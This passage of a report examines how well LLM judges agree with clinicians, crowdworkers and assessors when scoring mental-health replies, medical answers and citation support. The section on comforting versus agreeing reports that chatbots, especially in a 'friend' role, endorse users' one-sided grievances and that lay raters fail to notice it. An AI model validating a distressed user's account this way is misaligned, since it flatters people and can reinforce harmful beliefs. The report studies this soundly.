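| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp 13B, trained on EmplifAI | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow 8B, trained on EmplifAI | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

The judge gave all 100 of o3-pro's conversations a 5. This is a *ceiling effect*, where every reply above a certain quality gets the top score and the scale can't separate good replies from better ones. The Pearson correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the spread of the judge's scores, which is zero. Subtracting a point for leniency would turn every 5 into a 4, and the scores still wouldn't distinguish between the conversations. A constant correction would also be wrong for the two weakest models, which the judge scored lower than the crowdworkers did.

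The ceiling effect hid a real disagreement between the judge and the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated o3-pro and the DeepSeek model almost equally, but the judge's scores for the two models differed by 0.75 points. She and colleagues read the conversations where the two sets of ratings differed most. o3-pro's responses as the supporter were polite, correct and constructive. One pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to put it right. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress before trying to fix anything.

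She and colleagues suggest choosing a judge that is more capable than the models it rates. That may help, but it may not be necessary, since the crowdworkers noticed the problem even though they couldn't write better dialogues than o3-pro. An easier first step is to count how many replies get the top score. If most do, the developer can write a more demanding description of a 5 or ask the judge to compare replies in pairs.

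### Comforting someone and agreeing with them

The crowdworkers in EmplifAI wanted validation, and so do many people in distress. *What Users Cannot See* examines the risk that a chatbot will validate a person's interpretation of events along with their feelings. Its rubric has nine behaviours. The rater first decides whether each one is present and, if it is, rates its strength from 1 to 4. The behaviours form three groups:

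- *Soothe* means comforting the person, by treating the feelings as understandable, calming them or affirming the person's worth.
- *Reframe* means offering another way to see the situation, explaining the person's reaction or gently questioning a moral judgement.
- *Endorse* means agreeing with the person's account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame, or intensifying the emotion.

If the sleepless user writes that her manager fired her out of spite, the chatbot can soothe her ("That must have been a horrible day"), reframe the event ("Could the budget cuts have played a part?"), or endorse her account ("She clearly had it in for you"). Endorsement isn't always a fault, because the manager may really have been spiteful, but the chatbot risks treating one side of the story as settled.

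GPT-5.6 Luna wrote replies to Reddit posts. Two trainee or trained counsellors from a university counselling programme, two judge models and a group of lay people then scored the replies with the rubric. The agreement figures are weighted kappas calculated on about 60 replies.

| Group | Between the two experts | Qwen3.8-Max and the experts' average | Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | Lay average and the experts' average |
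|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

On Endorse, both judges agreed with the experts' average better than the experts agreed with each other. Averaging cancels some of each expert's error, which makes the average easier to agree with than a single expert, so this result doesn't show that the judges are better than the experts.

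The Spearman–Brown formula shows roughly how much easier it is to match the experts' average than a single expert, if kappa behaves like a correlation and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts who agree at 0.40 produce an average with a reliability of 2 × 0.40 / (1 + 0.40) = 0.57, so a perfect judge would reach about √0.57 = 0.76, compared with the judges' 0.63 and 0.65. On Soothe, a perfect judge would reach about 0.94, but both judges agreed with the average less than the experts agreed with each other, even though the average is the easier target. The experts' agreement on Endorse is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

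The two judge models agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.78, more closely than either agreed with the experts, so they may share scoring tendencies that the experts don't have.

Lay people often missed endorsement even when the rubric asked about it. Based on the majority rating from about three people per reply, they detected 18 of the 30 instances that both experts marked (60%, interval 42% to 75%). They rarely reported endorsement where the experts agreed there was none.

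Their general ratings didn't reveal it either. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to respond as a close friend, as a therapist or with no particular role (the default). Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay people rated the helpfulness of the friend's replies at 2.87, the therapist's at 2.78 and the default's at 2.73. Those ratings would give a developer no reason to avoid the friend role, which agrees more readily with users' grievances.

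The gap in endorsement between friend and therapist was only about 0.3 standard deviations, so lay people might have noticed it and thought it unimportant. They were also rating replies to strangers' posts, and nobody measured whether endorsement left those strangers better or worse off.

### Choosing a judge prompt by agreement with clinicians

A team without its own clinicians can use published ratings to choose a prompt. Shi and colleagues wrote five empathy prompts for GPT-4o, tested them against the average expert ratings in CounselBench and kept the one that agreed best, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. That prompt describes every point on a scale from 1 to 5. It instructs the judge not to confuse empathy with correctness, safety or detail, and not to rate a generic suggestion to see a professional as highly empathic unless it also feels warm.

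This is a better basis for choosing a prompt than a developer's impression, but 0.76 is probably optimistic for new data. The best result among five prompts is partly due to luck, and Shi and colleagues report no test of the winning prompt on ratings that weren't used to choose it. The 367 answers came from only four sources, whose average empathy ranged from 2.72 to 4.22. A judge can therefore score well by recognising each source's typical style, even if it can't tell which of two answers from the same source is more empathetic. Shi and colleagues treat the scores as specific to this benchmark, which covers just 100 distinct questions.

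They also tested the prompt on pairs of replies to everyday and factual questions, which GPT-4o models had written to differ in empathy. The GPT-4o judge agreed with people's ratings of which reply was more empathic 78% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 80% of the time. Both were less reliable when the difference was subtle.

### When clinicians disagree

The experts in CounselBench agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.83 depending on the quality being rated. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about high-risk problems, such as psychosis and eating disorders. They agreed poorly, with ICCs from 0.09 to 0.30, although they used a shared, calibrated rubric with eight factors. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

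In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches none of the psychiatrists' views of good care. For example, if a safety-first psychiatrist gives a reply 1 because it doesn't mention a crisis line, and a colleague gives it 5 because it keeps a suicidal person talking, a judge model that gives it 3 matches the average but disagrees with both psychiatrists.

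Three raters are too few to show how common these philosophies are, and some of the disagreement may come from some raters scoring more harshly than others. Alpha can be negative, as it was on one factor (−0.20), even when raters don't dispute which replies are better. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 2 and another gave every reply a 4, alpha would be about −1. The replies may also have differed less in quality than those in CounselBench, which would lower the ICC. Still, Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes a later poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, in which ratings of safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly.

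More training might help. The clinicians who rated conversations for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental-health conversations, were trained and calibrated on its rubric. But the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also had a calibrated rubric, so a developer working on suicide risk should have a person review the replies that clinicians disagree on instead of averaging the scores.

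### Clinical uses the evidence supports

Judge models are good enough to compare chatbots' average guidance and informativeness on single questions. They can also provisionally rank chatbots on empathy when the chatbots differ widely and the scores aren't bunched at the top of the scale. Agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 with experts is enough to estimate how often a chatbot soothes, reframes or endorses across thousands of replies, and to choose which replies a clinician should read first. Errors on single replies are acceptable in these uses, as long as clinicians also read a random sample to find what the judge missed.

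The evidence doesn't support letting a judge model decide alone whether a reply is sent to someone in crisis, or treating a high safety score or a low toxicity score as proof that a chatbot is safe. It also doesn't show that patients benefit, because none of these studies followed anyone to see whether they got better. Nearly all the replies answered a single message, while a chatbot's dangerous agreement with a user may build up over weeks.

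For the user who stopped her antidepressant, the developer needs a narrower question than "How safe is this reply?", such as "Does the reply encourage the person to stop or change a prescribed medicine without speaking to a clinician?" The developer can then write a hundred replies that do this and a hundred similar ones that don't, have clinicians confirm the labels, and count how many of the dangerous replies the judge fails to flag.

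## Scoring helpfulness and conversational manner

People expect a helpful answer to be correct, cover what matters, fit their need, save them effort and be pleasant to read, but these aims can conflict. The chatbot's tip about waking times takes the sleepless user five seconds to read, which may be all she can manage at three in the morning, but it doesn't tell her when to see a doctor. A nurse who asked the same question while writing a leaflet would find the reply nearly useless.

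Researchers define helpfulness differently too. Badawi and colleagues defined it as the capacity to reduce distress, while Zheng and colleagues listed it beside accuracy, depth and creativity and asked for one score covering them all. The judge prompt also needs to specify who is asking. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a set of openly documented medical models, includes a judge prompt stating that the reader is a clinician unless the question indicates otherwise. Without that line, the judge might mark down technical language that a doctor would want.

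### Overall ratings and expert checklists

With an overall rating, each rater decides how much each of these aims matters. On MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two AI answers to a medical question, at least two clinicians reviewed each of 1,325 pairs. All reviewers of a pair gave the same verdict (one answer, the other, or equal) on only 576 pairs, or 43%. According to *MeditronFO*, the kappa between two clinicians was 0.22. A more capable model was not necessarily a better judge of these pairs. On the unanimous pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians less (0.40) than five smaller open models (0.45 to 0.59).

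The main alternative is a checklist that experts write for each question. One for the sleepless user might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends getting up at the same time every day | +5 |
| Asks how long the sleeplessness has lasted | +4 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 |
| Promises an improvement that the evidence doesn't support | −4 |

The chatbot's reply earns 5 points for the tip and loses 4 for claiming that the tip halves the time people spend awake. It therefore scores 1 of the 12 available points, or 8%, although the judge had given it a 5 for helpfulness. The points are still somebody's opinion, but a developer can see which criteria the reply failed and argue about them.

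OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 5,000 realistic medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and instruction-following, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a judge model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one.

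Checklists are expensive, and responses get no credit for good ideas that the checklist omits. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, reduces both problems. A language model drafts each checklist from a real doctor's reply, then physicians revise it and remove criteria that fit only that doctor's wording.

### HealthBench's grader and the physicians

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians who had judged whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with a criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Because physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. *Does the Citation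 Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

The newer *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as the grader. It scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705), while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. So both graders do about as well on these criteria as another physician would.

That is a modest standard, because the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Treating every case as if it had two raters gives a chance-corrected kappa of about 0.36. This is higher than the 0.22 for overall preferences on MOOVE, but the questions were different, so the checklist may not be the reason. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and another 15.8% depended on the criterion. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, but it includes real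 differences between good and bad answers, so it isn't a measure of disagreement.

Their most useful finding for a developer is that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A test message with only the words "I can't sleep" will therefore probably divide raters more than one that includes how long the problem has lasted and what the person has tried.

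The comparison with physicians also leaves out most of the checklist, because it covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's checklists to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and only 15% of the 41,180 criteria were shared. Physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation, and graders differ considerably on those. The table shows scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b, under three graders. "Hard" is a subset of difficult conversations, and "Consensus" uses only the shared criteria.

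| Grader | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

GPT-4.1 graded a separate run of the model, but Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differed by 16 points on the hard ones. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria and more lenient on the conversation-specific ones, so a fixed correction wouldn't make their scores comparable. The physicians' labels don't cover the conversation-specific criteria, so they can't be used to determine which grader is right about them. A team that cites HealthBench's agreement figures should have experts check a sample of those criteria too.

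OpenAI's 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians write and finalize each checklist. OpenAI now reports results on both tests alongside direct comparisons by physicians. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. One quality they rated was "health decision helpfulness", for which they judged how well an answer would help someone decide, without observing whether it did.

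### What users' ratings measure

One way to find out whether an answer helped is to ask the users. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how far users' ratings of a model depend on what they have been told about it. Each of 162 people worked with one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page describing their model. The description was accurate for a third of them, oversold the model to another third, for example by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5, and undersold it to the rest.

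Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. A GPT-5 judge also scored each person's work. More capable models led to better work (p = 0.0006), but how the model was described had no detectable effect.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's opinion of the model. The coefficients below are standardised, so 0.47 means a one standard deviation rise in the predictor went with a 0.47 standard deviation rise in the rating.

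| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Judged quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. The method probably explains part of the contrast, because the same person supplied the ratings, expectations and confidence in one session, and a good mood could raise all three. The quality scores came from a judge model, and errors in them would hide a real relationship.

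The judge's agreement with humans therefore matters here. Three members of the research team's lab rated 54 submissions per task. The average correlation between two of them was 0.298, and the judge's correlation with their average was 0.301. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But the judge had the easier target, an average of three ratings. If two raters correlate at ρ and their errors are independent, a fourth equally good rater would correlate with the average of the three at

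r = √3 × ρ / √(1 + 2ρ)

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Task | Between two raters | Judge and the raters' average | Expected for a fourth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Job message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

On the picture task, where the judge could compare the submission with a target, it did slightly better than a fourth rater would. On the two open-ended tasks, it reached only about half the expected correlation. Its scores for those tasks still separated stronger models from weaker ones, but they are too rough to prove that users ignore quality.

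The experiment shows that a description of a model can change users' opinions of it without detectably changing the work they produce with it. User satisfaction ratings and judge scores can therefore measure different things. If a chatbot's ratings fall after an advertising campaign while its judge scores stay level, both may be accurate. A team that wants to validate a judge of answer quality against user ratings should hide the model's name or, as Morabito and colleagues suggest, record what users expected beforehand.

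### Rating a chatbot's manner

Whether people like an answer depends partly on its manner, such as how cautious or long-winded it is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 replies from 25 models to everyday requests. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on five qualities, but none rated replies from its own company's models. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of these replies.

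The correlation between human and judge ratings of individual replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlations to between 0.38 and 0.78, as expected when errors on single replies cancel out.

| Quality | Agreement among humans (ICC) | Agreement among judges (ICC) | Humans and judges, averaged by model (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
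| Guardedness (caution, refusals) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness (adapting, engaging) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (originality, opinions) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgement) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The human figures are for an average of several ratings, while the judge figures are for a single judge, so the judges' advantage in consistency is larger than it looks. Contreras also chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of judge scores, which tends to raise the correlations. Even so, the judges' scores are reasonable evidence that one model is more guarded than another, but poor evidence that a particular reply is too deferential.

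The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with models' average word counts at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Much of this gap may come from having too few human ratings, rather than from judges relying more on length than people do. The human averages were noisy, with a reliability of only 0.31, so their correlation with any other measure could hardly exceed √0.31 = 0.56. Correcting for that noise raises 0.44 to about 0.79, though the correction is rough with only 25 models.

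### A bias that all the judges share

Contreras also had the 25 models describe themselves by rating statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". For responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at 0.18. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. One possible explanation is that training gives language models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

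The evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant in a single test (p = 0.04) but would not remain so after correcting for testing five qualities, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. On verbosity, the self-descriptions were closer to the human ratings (0.40) than to the judges' (0.20). Still, the result suggests a weakness in the common safeguard of using several judges and reporting how well they agree.

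Suppose two judges' scores consist of the true quality q, a bias b that they share, and separate random errors:

J₁ = q + b + e₁

J₂ = q + b + e₂

If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between the judges is

r = (σq² + σb²) / (σq² + σb² + σe²)

where σ² is the variance of each part. The shared bias appears in the numerator along with quality, so it counts as agreement. Let quality have a variance of 1 and the errors 0.5. Without any bias, the judges correlate with each other at 0.67 and each correlates with quality at 0.82. Adding a shared bias with a variance of 1 raises their agreement to 0.80 and lowers their correlation with quality to 0.63.

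Averaging more judges' scores doesn't remove the shared bias b, so even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only 0.71. Barring judges from rating their own company's models doesn't help if all companies' judges have the same bias. To detect it, a team needs a measure that doesn't share the bias, such as human ratings or a countable feature of the text.

### When a longer answer is better

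Length is one such countable feature, but a judge that prefers longer answers isn't necessarily biased. Adding "See a doctor if this lasts more than a few weeks" would make a chatbot's reply longer and more helpful, while repeating its sympathy in different words would only make it longer. A correlation between scores and length can't show whether the judge is rewarding useful additions or padding. Checklists make this harder to determine because most of their points are for including things. Of the criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 70% describe content to include and the rest describe content to avoid.

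In *MeditronFO*, further medical training made six models write longer answers and raised all their HealthBench scores. OpenAI's published code includes an optional length adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | Average characters, before and after training | Gain in score | Gain after the length adjustment |
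|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 1,410 → 3,440 | +15.0 | +9.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 3,250 → 5,061 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4,749 → 5,509 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,233 → 4,534 | +3.5 | −3.3 |

The adjustment turned two gains into losses. But it deducts as many points for a warning about chest pain as for a paragraph of padding, so the adjusted figures aren't necessarily fairer. The breakdown by criterion is more informative. Most of the improvement was in completeness, with large gains on emergency referrals, so much of the extra text evidently contained things the physicians wanted. But it also seems to have hurt communication quality, which fell for four of the six models.

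The right length also depends on where people will read the answer. JD Health, the platform behind *MedRealMM*, strictly limits the length of each reply to keep doctors concise, so the benchmark's checklists include length limits. A thorough 5,000-character answer could be excellent in a report for a clinician but too long for JD Health's chat.

A developer can test whether a judge rewards length by making two longer versions of each reply, one that only restates its content and one that adds a checklist item it lacks. The helpfulness score should rise only for the second version. If it rises about as much for the first, the judge is rewarding length.

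## Scoring citation accuracy

The chatbot cited a hospital leaflet for the claim "It halves the time people spend awake at night." The leaflet is real and is about sleep, but it doesn't give that figure. A developer can find this out by asking separately whether the source exists, whether it is on topic and whether it supports the claim, instead of requesting one score. Some of these questions don't need a judge model.

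| Question | The leaflet | Who or what can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | A database search, then a person or a judge model with web access for doubtful cases |
| Does the link open? | Yes | A program |
| Is the source relevant to the claim? | Yes | A judge model or a person |
| Does it support the exact claim? | No | A judge model or a person, with the source's text |
| Does every claim that needs a source have one? | No, the tip itself has no link | A program can count links, but a judge model or a person must decide which sentences need one |
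| Did the system rely on the source? | Unknown | An experiment on the system |

A judge that reads only the finished answer cannot tell whether the system relied on the source. Some systems write first and add citations afterwards, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study of AI-written research reports. A leaflet cited afterwards could fully support a sentence that the model wrote from memory. To test whether the system relied on the leaflet, the developer would have to rerun the system without it, or with different advice in it, and see whether the answer changes.

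The developer also has to decide which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues use a program that splits a report into sentences and treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. Under that rule, the leaflet would correctly count as the source for the tip about waking times, but it would also count as the source for "I'm so sorry", which a leaflet can't support. If a citation covers only its own sentence, the tip has no source.

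### Citation precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. With half marks for partial support, the formulas are

precision = Σs / number of citations judged

recall = Σs / number of sentences

where s is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The recall formula assumes that somebody judges only one citation per sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. An answer has three sentences. One source partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50.

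A system can reach perfect precision by citing a source for one safe fact and leaving everything else unsourced, so recall is needed too. But recall counts every sentence, even those that need no source. The chatbot's reply has four sentences and one link, so its recall could not exceed 0.25 even if the leaflet contained the figure. For a conversational reply, a developer should remove the sentences that make no factual claim before calculating recall.

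### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC 2024

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has compared search systems since the 1990s. In 2024 it added a competition for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer that cites what the search found. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 topics.

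An assessor and GPT-4o each read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. The budget didn't cover judging later citations, so a sentence whose second source supported it could still count as unsupported. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels and produced 6,742 labels. The table shows the percentage of cases with each combination of assessor and GPT-4o labels. The totals are sums of the published figures.

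| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100.0 |

The two agreed exactly on 13.7 + 11.9 + 30.4 = 56% of pairs. Chance would produce 34% agreement with these totals, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises two-level disagreements four times as heavily as one-level ones. One-level disagreements make up 36.6% of pairs and two-level ones 7.4%, for a weighted total of 0.366 + 4 × 0.074 = 0.66. Chance would give 1.36, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.66/1.36 = 0.51.

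GPT-4o also gave higher support scores than the assessors, averaging 0.64 (0.461 + 0.5 × 0.359) compared with their 0.53 (0.408 + 0.5 × 0.245).

Single labels from GPT-4o are a poor basis for action. When GPT-4o's label was "full", the assessor agreed 66% of the time (30.4 / 46.1). When its label was "partial", the assessor agreed 33% of the time and chose "none" 42% of the time. If a developer used GPT-4o's labels to show readers a "partly supported" badge, the badge would usually be wrong by the assessors' standard.

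Yet the same labels worked well for ranking the systems. Thakur and colleagues averaged the labels for each system and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.884 for precision and 0.892 for recall, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties.

If GPT-4o is equally lenient toward every system, its leniency doesn't affect their ranking, and random errors shrink when scores are averaged. After subtracting the average leniency of 0.11, the difference between GPT-4o's score and the assessor's on a single sentence has a standard deviation of about 0.39, calculated from the table. Each system had about 150 labels (6,742 / 45), so if errors were independent, the error in its average would be about 0.39 / √150 = 0.03. On one topic a system had only about seven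 labels, so the error would be about 0.15. Consistent with this larger error, tau for precision was much lower, at 0.47, when Thakur and colleagues compared results for individual topics instead of whole systems.

### How much is partial support worth?

Much of the disagreement involves the middle category, partial support. One answer stated that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. The cited article quotes a source who found her "way less naive" after a breakup. GPT-4o chose partial support, and the assessor chose no support. GPT-4o's label seems better, since the article contains half of the claim, though it describes the effect of one breakup rather than of growing older.

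Giving a partially supported sentence half a mark is only a convention. A sentence with nine supported facts and an invented drug dose gets 0.5, and so does a sentence that shares one minor fact with its source. The choice of mark also changes how lenient the judge appears. If partial support scored 0, the averages in the TREC table would be 0.41 for the assessors and 0.46 for GPT-4o. If it scored 1, they would be 0.65 and 0.82. The gap more than triples because GPT-4o's leniency comes largely from choosing "partial" where the assessors chose "none".

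Asking only whether the source fully supports the sentence would raise exact agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47 on the same data, but the score would no longer distinguish a small gap from a complete mismatch. A better remedy is to split the sentence into separate claims before judging it, so that "less naive" and "more discerning" each get a yes or no.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues had another person label from scratch 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. On the topics where the assessors had also worked from scratch, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time, the assessor's 31% and neither 18%. GPT-4o and the assessors had agreed on 56% of all pairs in those topics. If the new labels were always right and the same person would have confirmed every label in that 56%, GPT-4o was right on 56 + 0.51 × 44 = 78% of all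 pairs and the assessors on 70%.

Both assumptions are generous, and a single reader's judgments are weak evidence. But the reader gave "full support" to half of the disputed pairs, while the assessors had given "no support" to 47% of them. The 0.11 gap may therefore partly reflect supporting statements that the assessors missed, which would make GPT-4o's average higher than theirs. Thakur and colleagues found cases where the assessor had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others where the assessor seemed to rely on memory instead of the passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing, ignoring the last part of a sentence, or choosing "partial" because the passage was on the same theme.

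Llama 3.1 405B, a second judge model, agreed with GPT-4o more than the human reader did (kappa 0.60 versus 0.29). This is weak support for GPT-4o's labels, because both models labeled about half of the disputed pairs "partial" and may share a tendency to use that label.

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement was 72%, which gives a kappa of 0.57 by the same calculation as before. The topics were different, so some of the increase may come from easier material. The assessors may also have noticed evidence they would have missed without the label, or deferred to it. Where they overruled GPT-4o, the independent reader still sided with GPT-4o more often than with them (52% to 37%), so their changes were not reliably corrections. A team that wants human labels as a check on its judge should hide the judge's labels from the assessors.

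### The 2025 TREC results

In 2025 the RAG competition used longer questions and a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. Upadhyay and colleagues compared support scores from the assessors and the judge on the same 17 questions. They found that the two rankings of systems agreed well overall, and they consider the judge a reliable substitute for the assessors when ranking systems. The judge scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did, but by varying amounts. The table shows precision for four of the systems.

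| System | Assessors | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| selector-agent-trim | 0.49 | 0.57 | +0.08 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 | +0.31 |

The assessors rated the first system far above the last, but the judge rated them almost equal. The last system ranked 17th on recall by the assessors' labels and 6th by the judge's. The overall ranking holds up because the systems range from having almost no supported sentences to having mostly supported ones. A developer comparing two versions of one product can't rely on such a wide range.

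In these results, citation accuracy was also a poor guide to an answer's usefulness. Among the 20 systems that assessors scored entirely by hand, the one with the most accurate citations (0.84) had the lowest score for covering the essential points (0.06). The system with the best coverage (0.39) had a citation precision of 0.36.

Agreement was weaker in a sister competition, RAGTIME, where systems wrote reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) counted a sentence as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it. Tau between the human-based ranking and that of an older judge, Llama 3 70B, was 0.663, which means that the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order. The highest human-based support score for any system was 0.643, and the judge gave that same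 system 0.934.

Those human-based scores should be treated with caution, though, because an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 labels missing, and Lawrie and colleagues filled them in with labels from GPT-5 Mini. The resulting scores correlated at 0.98, topic by topic, with scores calculated as if every missing label were "not supported". If a system had 93% of its sentences supported, but a third of its labels were missing and counted as "not supported", its score would fall to about 0.64. The missing labels could therefore explain much of the gap, although nobody knows how many of them a human would have marked as supported. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is close to solved for systems with reasonable checks, which fits the judge's scores better than the human-based ones.

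### Eight newer judges

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC compared eight judge models. They started with a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or attaching the wrong source. This gave them 624 pairs of claims and sources. For each pair, the judges assessed separately whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported it. One altered claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum, but cited a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

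Six models drafted the reference labels. A human then reviewed all 1,248 and settled the 378 for which the models' labels differed. By the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, so many unaltered claims evidently lacked support too.

| Judge | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
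| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
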